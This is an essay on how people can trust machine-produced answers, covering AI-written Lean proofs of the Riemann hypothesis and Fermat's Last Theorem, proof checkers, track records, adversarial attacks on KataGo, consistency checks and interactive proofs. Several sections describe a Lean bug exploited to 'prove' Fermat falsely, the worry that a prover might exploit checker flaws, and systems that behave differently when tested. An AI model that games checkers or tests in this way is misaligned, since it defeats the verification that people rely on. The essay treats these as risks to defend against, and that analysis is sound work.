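People need to check the formal statement most carefully, because a proof checker cannot test whether it means what its author intended. Suppose someone formalizes a theorem about exponents greater than 2 and mistakenly adds the condition that the exponent is less than 2. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem covers no cases and a short proof will pass. Less obvious pitfalls are common. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must return something for every input, so Mathlib assigns an arbitrary value there and excludes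 that point in its statement of the Riemann hypothesis. Someone who knows number theory can check a statement like this and the definitions behind it in a reasonable time. Other theorems in Mathlib use the same definitions, so an error in one would probably have caused problems already.

Axioms are statements that a proof may use without proving them. Mathematicians constantly rely on Lean's three standard axioms. One lets two statements that imply each other count as the same statement. Another lets a proof pick an example of something once it has established that an example exists. The third lets things that mathematicians have decided to treat as equivalent, such as 1/2 and 2/4, become equal. Lean can list the axioms behind any theorem, and the Riemann proof uses only these three. Somebody has to read the list, because if someone added "1 = 0" as an axiom, the kernel would accept it and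 then accept a proof of anything.

Even a perfect checker is no use if its logic is inconsistent. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system rich enough for ordinary mathematics can prove its own consistency, so the best anyone can do is show that one system is as safe as another. Two of the checkers that passed the Riemann proof, con-leche and con-ron, have been formally proved never to accept a proof of something false if set theory is sound. Trusting their logic therefore depends on trusting set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. Tao (2026) observes in *Mathematics in the age of AI* that these foundations have survived a century of strenuous testing.

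To believe the theorem, a person needs to trust one line of mathematics, three axioms, some checkers and a logic, but doesn't need to trust Claude. They could be just as confident if the 17 million lines had come from a person, a narrow search program or a random number generator.

### Fermat's Last Theorem

In September 2026, two months before the Riemann proof, Anthropic published a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995 in a 129-page paper that took other mathematicians months to verify, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*.

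Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* describes how Claude agents working in parallel wrote the 13-million-line Lean proof in eleven days in August. People occasionally suggested priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. The agents broke the argument into 29,511 theorems. Before working on a statement, they usually had other agents check that it was true, and they caught several false ones early. These checks saved a great deal of effort but did not make the result more certain, because a sound kernel would have rejected any proof of a false statement.

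Buzzard had a five-year grant of £1 million to formalize the same theorem. He compiled Anthropic's code himself, confirmed that its statement matched Mathlib's, and looked for cheating. He asked an agent to flag every line that was neither a definition nor a proof, and read the hundred or so it returned. They defined a convenience for writing proofs. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that he considered it extremely unlikely that a hack had completed the proof.

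He also thought that mathematicians learned nothing new from the formal proof. He put the odds that Wiles's proof was correct at 99.9%, and said that most number theorists would put them at 100%. The agents had closely followed a published account of Wiles's argument, so their work mostly confirmed what readers already believed. Nobody had a readable proof of the Riemann hypothesis to compare with Alpöge's code. Most mathematicians expected the hypothesis to be true, but their only reason to think anyone had proved it was that the checkers passed the code. The checkers' result therefore mattered far more for the Riemann hypothesis than for Wiles's theorem.

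### Is it knowledge?

Duede and Davey made the philosophical case for relying on a checker in 2024, when no AI proof was close to this size. They hold that their neural network can't give people a priori knowledge of the four color theorem, because nobody knows its method. But suppose an equally opaque machine stores a proof on a hard drive. The proof is too long for anyone to read, but each step is of a kind taught in logic classes. People can write a checker that goes through the steps as a person would. At any moment they could say what it is doing, such as verifying that inference 15,435 correctly uses modus ponens, the rule in the two-line theorem above.

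Duede and Davey argue that if the checker finds no errors, people know a priori that a correct proof exists, and therefore that the theorem is true. This knowledge comes from the transparent checker, so it doesn't matter that no human could follow the proof or the process that produced it. If a machine reports a theorem as proved but can't produce the proof, people have only inductive grounds for believing the theorem.

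If a proof checker passes a proof, the scope of the machine that found it doesn't matter. Gonthier and Werner built their formal proof of the four color theorem themselves with the help of a computer, whereas dozens of agents built the Fermat proof with hardly any help from people. Duede and Davey's argument applies equally to both.

By contrast, Tanswell and Berg argue in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics* that proofs from language models can never supply properly mathematical justification, even if the models become arbitrarily reliable. Their main argument adapts a puzzle from Ludwig Wittgenstein and Saul Kripke. A model learns from a finite number of examples, which always fit more than one rule. Kripke's "quus", for example, agrees with addition until the total passes some enormous number, and then gives different answers. A model that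 had learned quus would have a perfect record until it met such a total. Similarly, a model might have learned that 2 + 2 = 4 except on the 1,389th line of a proof.

One objection is that a mathematician's colleagues might have learned quus too. Tanswell and Berg answer that people share a biology and a culture, and that long experience has shown such differences to be rare and easy to correct. They compare language models to an alien intelligence, for which we have neither reassurance.

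They also don't think that human reading would solve the problem. They borrow the writer Cory Doctorow's terms "centaur", for a person assisted by a machine, and "reverse centaur", for a person who merely watches over a machine's work. People are bad at watching for rare errors, and they get worse as the errors become rarer. Experienced mathematicians know where human authors tend to slip, but a model can make mistakes anywhere, including in routine passages that no competent person would get wrong, and its prose is just as fluent when it does.

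These are good reasons not to accept a model's proof in ordinary language, but they are much weaker reasons not to accept a formal one. If Claude had taken 2 + 2 to be 5 on some line, the kernel would have rejected that line. Tanswell and Berg anticipate this reply and point out that a model usually has to translate the informal argument into formal language first. It might translate the theorem into something trivial, add extra axioms or make the argument circular. Someone who wants credit for a theorem might also trick the model into making one of these errors. To rule them out, a person would have to read the formal proof, and would be a reverse centaur again.

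In the Riemann case, though, people had written the formal statement before the proof existed. The volunteers' comparison file used only Mathlib, so no definition of Claude's could change what the statement meant. Extra axioms would have appeared in the list. Circular reasoning can't pass, because the kernel lets a theorem depend only on theorems it has already accepted. Nobody needed to read the 17 million lines to exclude any of these faults. The theorem also doesn't depend on whether the formal proof faithfully follows some informal argument of Claude's.

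The worry that a formal statement may not match what was intended is far more serious when the theorem is new as well as the proof. If a model invents thirty definitions and then proves something about them, a person has to check that every definition captures the intended idea, which is tedious and easy to get wrong.

Tanswell and Berg also object that a checker's verdict is only probabilistic, because people who accept it are relying on an error being unlikely. They compare it to the computer's work on the four color theorem. But a sound kernel gives a wrong answer only if something malfunctions, and the same is true of a careful mathematician reading a proof. Anyone who accepts the four color theorem as proved therefore has little reason to reject a checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

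### Can the prover attack the checker?

A machine's scope could also matter because a general system might exploit flaws in the checker. Duede and Davey take for granted that the prover isn't looking for them. The 1976 program could only test configurations, so it couldn't search for bugs in the computer. A general system that writes proofs can also find and exploit bugs in software. If it does this better than people, it might "prove" a false statement by using a flaw that no person knows about. A checker that is good enough for a narrow prover might then not be good enough for a general one.

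The danger comes from skill at finding bugs, which a narrow system could also have. A program that learned by trial and error to get proofs accepted might find a bug by chance without knowing anything else about software. But a general system is much more likely to be good at both mathematics and attacking software.

*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), by a Lean developer, explains why this question became pressing. For years Lean users had run several checkers in the hope that a bug in one would be absent from another, and they had found very few bugs that could let a false statement through. In 2026 language models became very good at finding bugs, and people briefly found many more in the Lean kernel, in other Lean checkers and in other proof assistants. Models were also writing ever longer proofs, and some people wondered whether an agent would find it easier to exploit a bug than to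 do the mathematics.

In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, the security company Trail of Bits describes a bug its staff found in Lean while trying out a method of code review with GPT-5.6, an OpenAI model. One of Lean's basic functions for handling text gave two different results for the same extreme input. By its logical definition the result was empty text, but the compiled version returned text that wasn't empty. Together these results proved a contradiction, from which one can prove anything. The company used it to write a few lines of Lean that "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem, and Lean displayed its usual marks of approval beside them.

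The trick depended on an option that lets a proof rely on the results of compiled code, not on a fault in the kernel. Using the option adds the whole compiler to what people have to trust. Lean records this as an additional axiom, so the false proof depended on four axioms instead of the standard three. Anyone who followed Lean's published advice on outside proofs would have noticed the extra one. Lean's developers merged a fix for part of the problem about three hours after the report and resolved the rest within five days.

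Breitner has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone explicitly asked it to, though he has seen publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky. His experience is reassuring because he is well placed to hear of such attempts, but he would not have seen an exploit that nobody noticed. It is safer to build checkers that can withstand such attempts.

Lean's developers have encouraged people to write more checkers, and a public collection now has 36. They also simplified Lean's logic to make checkers easier to write. Breitner thinks the real remedy is a verified checker, a program with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. Mario Carneiro had been working on one, lean4lean, for years, but Breitner looked for a quicker route. On July 30, 2026, he told Claude how he wanted to build a checker that would justify each of its steps in set theory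 as it ran. If the checker simplified an expression, for example, it would also have to prove that the old and new expressions stood for the same set. This would have certified each proof the checker accepted, without showing that the checker was right in general.

The extra bookkeeping made that design too slow, and he abandoned it after some weeks. But it led him toward con-leche, whose guarantee covers every proof it will ever accept. He had only just created con-leche when Alpöge released the Riemann proof and the community turned to con-leche to check it.

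People don't have to trust whoever wrote a verified checker, because they can examine the proof that it is sound. Breitner could therefore use Claude's help with a checker even though Claude also writes the proofs that need checking. Some other program has to check the soundness proof, so some trust is always needed. But an attacker would have to find flaws in several checkers, written in different programming languages, that all let the same false statement through.

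Burge's account, on which entitlement lapses when people have grounds for doubt, fits these events well. The bugs of 2026 were such grounds, and anyone who knew of them could no longer rely on a single checker's approval. The verified checkers removed much of that doubt. So a broader prover calls for a stronger checker, but it doesn't make a strong checker's verdict less reliable.

### Correct but not understood

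After the checks were complete, Buzzard said of the hypothesis, "At the minute, we don’t even know why the theorem is true". McBurnett (2026) quotes the remark in *After the heroes*, an essay about the ten days after the release.

Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, had warned in August that a verified proof of a major result might soon appear that no human understood well enough to explain. He divides solving a problem into five stages. Someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, and someone writes it up so that others can follow it. Other mathematicians then digest it, accepting it and using its ideas in their own work. Finally, they find its natural form and absorb it into textbooks, which he calls canonicalization. He expects AI and proof assistants to speed up the first two stages so much that a backlog of proofs will build up at the other three. Mathematics has always been short of proofs,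 and its journals, prizes and promotions are all still organized around that shortage.

He argues that mathematicians should therefore give less credit for being first to prove something and more for digestion. His most useful remark for someone judging a result is that the correctness of a formally verified proof "no longer depends on the reputation or the diligence of its author". But readers also relied on authors to show them where to slow down. Human authors tend to reveal which steps they found hard, through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and a model may polish these signs away.

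For some purposes correctness is enough. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the Riemann hypothesis, and all of them stopped depending on that assumption on the day the checkers finished. Anyone can use these theorems without understanding Alpöge's proof. But people who want to apply the proof's methods to another problem, or to know whether it contains a new idea, have to understand it.

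A long proof doesn't always hide a complicated idea. In October 2026 OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker claim than the Riemann hypothesis that keeps the zeros a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Superinteressante gives the length of OpenAI's paper as 49 pages, while Hindustan Times gives it as 199. Maksym Radziwiłł, a mathematician at New York University, found the paper horribly written and thought any journal would have rejected it. A few weeks later he said that he had reduced the argument to half a page. He had to understand the argument to do that, so this kind of shortening is quite good evidence that mathematicians have begun to absorb a proof.

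McBurnett reports that Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, have shortened the Riemann proof too, to about 300,000 lines, roughly 58 times shorter than before. Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo directed three AI systems to write a 265-page guide, and later a 45-page outline of the shortened proof. Jimmie Adriazola of Arizona State University produced a 73-page account with Claude's help and marked the steps that it takes on trust. AI may therefore also help with the later stages of Tao's chain. But a kernel cannot check whether an explanation is good, or even whether it describes the code fairly. At an early stage, Rubinstein's guide still relied on 13 assumptions that it did not prove, at a central point in the argument. Readers have to judge such guides much as they would judge any other prose from a language model.

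In at least one case, people verified a proof before they fully understood it. In 2020 the Fields medalist Peter Scholze challenged Lean users to check a theorem of his and Dustin Clausen's, because he still had some doubts about the proof. Johan Commelin led the team that did it, and they needed to make only minor corrections. According to the slides in Lean (2026), the team verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it, using Lean as a guide. Scholze said afterwards that Lean had helped in finding a way through the "thick jungle" of the argument. It helped by keeping track of what remained to be proved at each point, and many people may come to understand the Riemann proof in this way.

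### A proof by a person

Within hours of Alpöge's announcement, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford. Masullo claimed to prove the generalized hypothesis, and Vakil said people had written all of it without AI. Any specialist could read its ordinary mathematical prose, but nobody could say whether it was right, even though Brian Conrad, a specialist at Stanford, had already spent months on it.

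Experts had to judge the proof partly by what they knew of the people involved. Vakil's and Conrad's interest counted in its favor, but an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed, and many specialists preferred to wait. They didn't need such clues to judge Alpöge's code, and the Lean and Mathlib communities announced their full confidence in it after a day.

About ninety people and their coding agents then began translating Masullo's manuscript into Lean. By the end of November they had found 293 statements that were false as printed. Many such errors in a long human proof are slips that an expert can repair, and mathematicians have always tolerated them. But they also found that the whole claim depended on one step, which was equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis itself. Alpöge's proof therefore shows that the step is true, but by an argument that isn't in the manuscript.

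## How far does a record of success support an answer that nobody can check?

Few machine answers come with a formal proof, so people have to judge most of them partly by the record behind them, as specialists first judged Masullo's manuscript. If a machine has been reliable on questions people could check, they infer that it is probably right about the others. Tymoczko's premise about carefully written programs is an inference of this kind. Such an inference is stronger when the record is longer and the checked questions more closely resemble the unchecked one.

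### A thousand right answers

Suppose people have checked a thousand of a machine's answers and found no errors. The machine may still get some questions of that kind wrong. If its error rate were 0.3%, the chance of a perfect thousand would be 0.997 to the thousandth power, or about 5%. We can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.3%. For any perfect record, this limit is roughly three divided by the number of checked answers, so bringing it down to one in a million takes about three million checked answers, all correct.

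A record of a thousand answers, all correct, is good evidence that the next answer will be right, but poor evidence that the next thousand will all be right. Someone who at first considers every error rate equally likely should, after seeing this record, give the next answer a 99.9% chance of being right, but put the chance that the next thousand are all right at only 50%.

A long argument is like a long run of answers, since one wrong step can ruin it. If each of 10,000 steps is 99.99% reliable and mistakes are independent, the chance that every step is right is 0.9999 to the power 10,000, or about 37%. Raising that to 99% would require an error rate of about one in a million per step, and nobody could show that a machine was that reliable without checking about three million steps. A wrong step doesn't always make the conclusion false. Schmidt found an error in the four color proof, for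 example, but the theorem is true. Still, a reader who can't check the steps can't tell whether a mistake affects the conclusion. A proof checker removes the need to estimate reliability this way because it checks every step.

All of these figures apply only if the new question is of the same kind as the checked ones, as if all had been drawn at random from one pool. That is seldom true of the questions people most want answered. People can check an answer if somebody already knows it or there is a quick way to confirm it, and questions with neither are usually harder in other ways too. A system that behaves differently when tested could even have a perfect record and be unreliable everywhere else.

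### How people know that chess engines are better

Nobody doubts that chess engines outplay people, even though people can't check the engines' deepest moves. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, Manheim explains how this is possible by imagining someone in 1970 who wants to measure the progress of chess programs. Grandmasters' grades of the programs' moves would have been a good guide for decades. By the late 1990s, the moves that grandmasters preferred were no longer always the ones that won, and ten years later their grades would have meant nothing. A grandmaster who loses every game to two engines can't necessarily tell which of them is stronger.

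Games against people reveal little about the strength of an engine that wins all of them, so engines play each other, and the rules decide who won. Games against a slightly weaker engine reveal much more, and a chain of such engines leads back down to human players. Chess ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised, turn the results into a scale. A player rated D points above an opponent should score an average of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) per game, counting a draw as half a point. A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of about 91%, and 800 points gives 99%.

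The scale also shows how little a short record can establish. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with two wins, one loss and three draws. Newman (2025), in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, calls this "a near thing" and thinks that Stockfish, running on a laptop, would now easily beat Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the best player in history. By Manheim's account, engines became far better than the best human players about a decade after Deep Blue.

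This method requires opponents and a rule that picks the winner, and medicine has neither. Researchers usually test diagnostic systems on cases that experts have labeled. Manheim imagines a system that finds cancer on a scan where no person can see it. Its score would go down, because the experts labeled the patient healthy. Someone could discover that the system was right by checking a year later which patients had developed cancer, but he doubts that anyone would bother. Treatment worries him more. If a machine prescribed something better than any doctor would, doctors would reject the advice as a mistake, so no outcome would show that it was right.

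### A test with the answers at the back

The study behind Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence*, published in *Science* in October 2026, has this limit. It tested MAI-DxO, in which a language model plays a panel of five doctors who debate what to ask the patient and which tests to order. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the system correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. Generalist physicians, who could consult reference materials, correctly diagnosed 36.1%. On 325 emergency department cases, the system scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%.

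These are large differences, but they depend partly on which people the system was compared with. Specialists or whole teams usually handle cases this hard, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* notes that the comparison included neither. Most of the system's skill came from the underlying general model. GPT-5 with a short prompt and no panel scored 78.9% on the journal cases.

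*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. Each case began with two or three sentences about a patient. The physician or machine then asked questions and ordered tests, and a language model with the whole case file, including the diagnosis, supplied the results. Another model compared the final answer with the published diagnosis on a five-point scale, and a score of 4 or 5 counted as correct. Physicians graded 112 of the answers and disagreed with this automatic judge on only five.

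The test therefore measures how often a machine agrees with the journal. Suppose the hospital had missed a second, unrelated disease, and the machine named both. The rubric gives a 3 to an answer that adds an unrelated diagnosis to the correct one, so the machine would fail the case. Ordering another medical test wouldn't help, because if the hospital had never run it, the model supplying the results made up a realistic result that was consistent with the rest of the case. A result that contradicted the journal was therefore very unlikely.

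The comparison with generalists still holds. The journal's answers are a good standard for them, because each hospital had real test results and much more time. But nobody can score above 100%, so the test can't distinguish the best possible doctor from a machine far better than any doctor. Microsoft plans a study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston that will compare the system's recommendations for real patients with doctors' decisions. When the two disagree, somebody will have to follow the patients to find out which was right.

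### KataGo

Elo's scale gives each player a single number, so it assumes that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A will usually beat C. Experiments with Go contradicted that assumption. Two players take turns placing stones on a board, and a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo, a free program released in 2019, learned the game by playing against itself. Before each move it looks ahead at possible continuations, and its developers measure this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions it examines. With 4,096 visits per move it is far stronger than any person.

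In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. This attacker could submit any position to KataGo's network and see the output, but had no access to the network's inner workings. During a game it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules that computers use. Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing until passing could no longer change the result, and the attacker lost all of its next thousand games.

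They trained a new attacker against the repaired program, with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The attacker led KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% until just before the capture, often until one move before. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% against ten million visits, which can take more than an hour per move on good home hardware. Yet it played so badly in general that human amateurs beat it. Since KataGo beat professionals, no single scale of strength could rank all these players.

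One member of the team, a strong Go player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games, then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, which would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone.

By then many enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo for about three years, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of them had exploited this weakness. KataGo's record was very large, but it came from ordinary games, in which such rings rarely form.

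### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started a small share of its training games, at first 0.08%, from positions with these rings. The new versions learned to beat the original attacker. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this repair and two others by training new attackers against each.

For their own repair, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo, repeating this for nine rounds. The final version almost always beat the attackers it had trained against, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the compute used to train that version, won 81% of games against it at 512 visits. At 4,096 visits the new attacker won only 4%, so this repair did make attacks harder.

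The remaining repair tested a theory about the cause. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it builds up its view of the board from small patches. Its developer suspected that it had learned a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, and that the rule failed for large rings. Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program that used a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program reached the level of top professionals but had the same weakness. The researchers now suspect the training method, since a program that plays only against itself may never explore such positions.

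The table shows how often the attackers won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the repairs by the research group FAR.AI, and the others come from Wang and colleagues and Tseng and colleagues.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no repair | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
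| KataGo, December 2023, with more of this training | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, with more of this training | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on newer attacks as well | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| The vision transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows don't show a steady trend, partly because each new attacker had different training. One attacker also found a weakness unrelated to rings. It got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no reason, and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

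*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still lists KataGo's vulnerability to such attacks as an unsolved flaw in programs that train this way. The paper studies programs that find a winning reply to every possible defense in a small part of the board. Their output is a proof, so nobody needs to rely on a record of success for those problems.

People still use KataGo as a measuring instrument. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) uses KataGo's estimates of who will control each point to measure the tension in a game. The results hardly changed when KataGo's search went from 20 visits to 200. Using KataGo this way is reasonable for ordinary games, which is where its record comes from, but agreement between a shallow search and a deeper one would not reveal a mistake that both make.

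For a typical question, the average record is a better guide than the failures these attackers went looking for, because most questions don't come from an opponent. A doctor's patients, for example, aren't designed to fool a diagnostic system. But people also ask machines unusual questions, such as open problems, and those may differ from the checked cases as much as the rings did.

### Finding errors without knowing the answers

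Any decent player could recognize the captured rings as mistakes afterwards. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, try to catch such mistakes without an opponent or a known answer. They ask a machine related questions whose right answers must fit together in a way that people can verify. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup, it must give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting past the group stage. If it doesn't, at least one of the forecasts is wrong, though nobody knows which.

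Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess engine, on 400,000 positions. Leela rates each position from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Swapping the two sides' pieces and the turn to move makes no difference to the player whose turn it is, so the rating should stay the same. It changed by more than 0.25 in only about 0.01% of positions. Playing the move Leela recommends shouldn't change the rating much either, but it did so by more than 0.25 in 0.2% of positions, or about 800 of them. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, Leela's estimate fell to zero, because the move gave White a chance to checkmate.

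Eight times as much search reduced the number of failures only by a factor of 3 to 6.6. A program that looked for bad cases found up to nine times as many as random sampling did, which fits what happened with KataGo.

Language models did much worse at forecasting. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for the probability that an event would happen and, separately, for the probability that it wouldn't. For 10.9% of the events, the two answers added up to less than 80% or more than 120%. A harder check used Bayes' rule, under which the probability of A given B, times the probability of B, must equal the probability of B given A, times the probability of A. GPT-4 failed it 58.8% of the time. The older GPT-3.5 was worse on every check. In a test on bail decisions, GPT-3.5 refused bail to 78 of 1,560 suspects but granted it when the researchers made their criminal records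 worse.

These checks can show that a machine is wrong but not that it is right. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question passes the check on opposite events, though its answers carry no information. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues therefore tested whether more consistent forecasters are also more accurate. They measured inconsistency by how much money a trader could make from it. If a forecaster gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader can sell it a bet on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1.

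Paleka and colleagues compared these scores with the accuracy of several models' forecasts on questions that had since been settled. The more consistent models were generally more accurate. Scores on a check of conditional probabilities correlated most strongly with accuracy, at 0.92 on questions from forecasting websites and 0.71 on questions from news articles. The check on opposite events had a correlation of 0.60 on the first set and −0.36 on the second, so it was not a reliable guide to accuracy.

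They then automatically corrected one model's forecasts to make them more consistent with each other. The forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the correction, but did not reliably become more consistent on other checks or more accurate. Consistency is useful evidence only if nobody optimizes for it, because a machine optimized for consistency can learn to pass the checks without learning anything about the world.

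For a question like the merger, a consistency check may still be the best available test of the answer itself. The company can ask Claude the same question in different words, or ask which facts would reverse the advice and then change those facts. If the advice is reversed when someone only reorders the paragraphs, the company should ignore it, however good Claude's record is elsewhere.

### Two narrow systems with useful records

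People can sometimes learn from a successful machine as well as trust its record. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to learn from AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that mastered chess by playing against itself. They searched its network for patterns of activity that corresponded to chess ideas and kept those that seemed new to human play and teachable. Four top grandmasters tried puzzles built around these ideas, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles, on which all four did better.

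Four grandmasters are a small sample, and the puzzles counted AlphaZero's own choice as the right answer. The MAI-DxO study, by contrast, scored the machine against a human diagnosis. The grandmasters' improvement shows that they came to agree with AlphaZero more often, but the only evidence that agreeing with it is a good idea is its record of winning. Once grandmasters have learned an idea, though, they can try it in their own games and drop it if it loses.

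A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids that folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts that shape from the order of the amino acids. In 2020 it entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict shapes that laboratories have worked out but not yet published, so the answers couldn't have been in its training data. Its median score was about 92 out of 100. DeepMind later released predictions for more than 200 million proteins, roughly a thousand times as many shapes as laboratories have determined, and nobody will check most of them.

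AlphaFold gives each amino acid in a prediction a confidence score from 0 to 100, and DeepMind classes scores above 90 as very high and those below 50 as very low. People can test both the predictions and the scores on proteins of known shape, where high scores mostly go with small errors. In 2023 Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared predictions directly with data from X-ray experiments. In the parts with very high scores, the errors were about twice as large as in good experimental structures, and about a tenth of those parts had errors serious enough to make them useless for designing drugs. They concluded that predictions are valuable hypotheses but don't replace experiments.

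So a biologist with an unchecked prediction knows AlphaFold's average accuracy, its confidence score for the part of the protein she cares about, and an estimate of how often such scores mislead. But that estimate comes from proteins whose shapes laboratories could determine, and it may not hold for proteins that are hard to study because they are unusual. Some proteins also switch between two shapes, and AlphaFold normally predicts only one.

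### Deep records and wide ones

A narrow system like AlphaFold has a record of many checked answers to one kind of question, and its unchecked answers are to the same kind of question. KataGo shows that this doesn't guarantee they are right, because questions that seem to be of the same kind can differ in ways nobody has thought of. But when a task is that well defined, researchers can search for the system's weak points, and they found KataGo's.

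A general system's record covers many fields, but often includes few answers in the field where somebody needs it. Suppose people have checked 100,000 of its answers, a hundred in each of a thousand fields, and found no mistakes. Together, these answers put its overall error rate below 0.003%, but the hundred in any one field put its error rate there below only about 3%. The 0.003% figure applies to a new question if the machine is about equally reliable in every field, and the hundred answers in one field can't show that. Whether success in one field predicts success in another depends on how strongly the machine's abilities in different fields are correlated.

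A broad system can provide a kind of evidence that a narrow one can't. If a machine did well in every one of fifty fields that people tested, and those fields were a random sample, the same arithmetic as before would show with 95% confidence that it does badly in fewer than about 6% of fields. No record of chess games, however long, could support a claim like that. But nobody picked the fifty fields at random, and the sample leaves out the fields where people can't check anything. Machines may do worst in those fields since, as Newman observes, the easier a task is to measure, the easier it tends to be to automate.

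For the merger, the company could look for past cases in which Claude gave advice and the results are now known. If Claude had been right in all twelve cases it found, the true error rate could still be as high as 22%. The company would be lucky to find that many, and because developers replace their language models every few months, most of the cases would involve models no longer in use. Even with KataGo, Wang and colleagues found that an attack that worked on one version could fail on another, so each version had its own weaknesses.

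## How can people check a general system where no proof checker exists?

The company weighing a merger can't rely much on Claude's record, so it has to examine the advice itself. A proof checker can't help, because it needs a formal statement and "you should merge" isn't one. Much of what people want from general systems has the same problem. A research director asks which of forty projects deserves funding, and will never learn how the other thirty-nine would have gone. A ministry asks for a plan to keep a pension fund solvent until 2080. An AI company asks whether a safety method that works on today's models will work on one not yet built. The outcome comes too late to help with the decision, or never comes, and the machine may know far more about the subject than the person deciding.

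Computer scientists proved in the 1980s that a judge with limited computing power can sometimes check the answers of a machine with unlimited computing power, without trusting the machine or being able to do its work.

### Testing a machine that knows more than the judge

Suppose a machine reports that two networks of dots and lines are different. Two networks count as the same if renaming the dots of one can make its lines match the other's exactly. If the networks were the same, the machine could show this by giving the renaming, which anyone could check. To show that they are different, it would have to rule out every possible renaming, and two networks of 100 dots have about 10 to the power 158.

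To check a machine's claim that two networks are different, the judge secretly flips a coin to choose one of them. She renames its dots at random, shows the machine the result and asks which network she started from. If the networks are different, the shuffled copy matches only one of them, and a powerful enough machine always answers correctly. If they are the same, the copy is equally likely to have come from either, so even an unlimited machine can only guess. A machine that falsely claimed a difference has a 1 in 2 chance of passing one round and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of passing twenty.

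For example, network A might be a ring of six dots and network B two separate triangles. Both have six dots and six lines, and every dot touches two lines, but however they are shuffled, A is in one piece and B is in two. This is easy to see with six dots. With thousands, the judge might not know how to tell the networks apart, but she can still run the test because she only has to flip her coin, shuffle a network and compare the answer with the coin.

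Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced tests of this kind, called interactive proofs, in 1985, and László Babai developed a similar idea independently. In 1992 Adi Shamir published a proof that IP = PSPACE. IP is the class of questions on which a judge with modest computing time can test a machine with unlimited computing power in this way. PSPACE is the class of questions that a computer can answer with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. "Modest" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. PSPACE includes questions such as who wins a board game from a given position, if the game must end within a moderate number of moves. So in principle a machine could convince a judge that a chess move wins even if no grandmaster can see why. A real chess engine couldn't do this, because it estimates who will win instead of working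 through every possible reply.

The theorem holds against any machine, so the judge doesn't need to know what else the machine is good at. But it assumes that the machine can't predict the judge's coin flips. In the test above, the result of the coin flip must also stay secret. Goldwasser and Michael Sipser proved in 1986 that other tests can settle the same questions with flips the machine can see, but even then the machine must answer before the next flip.

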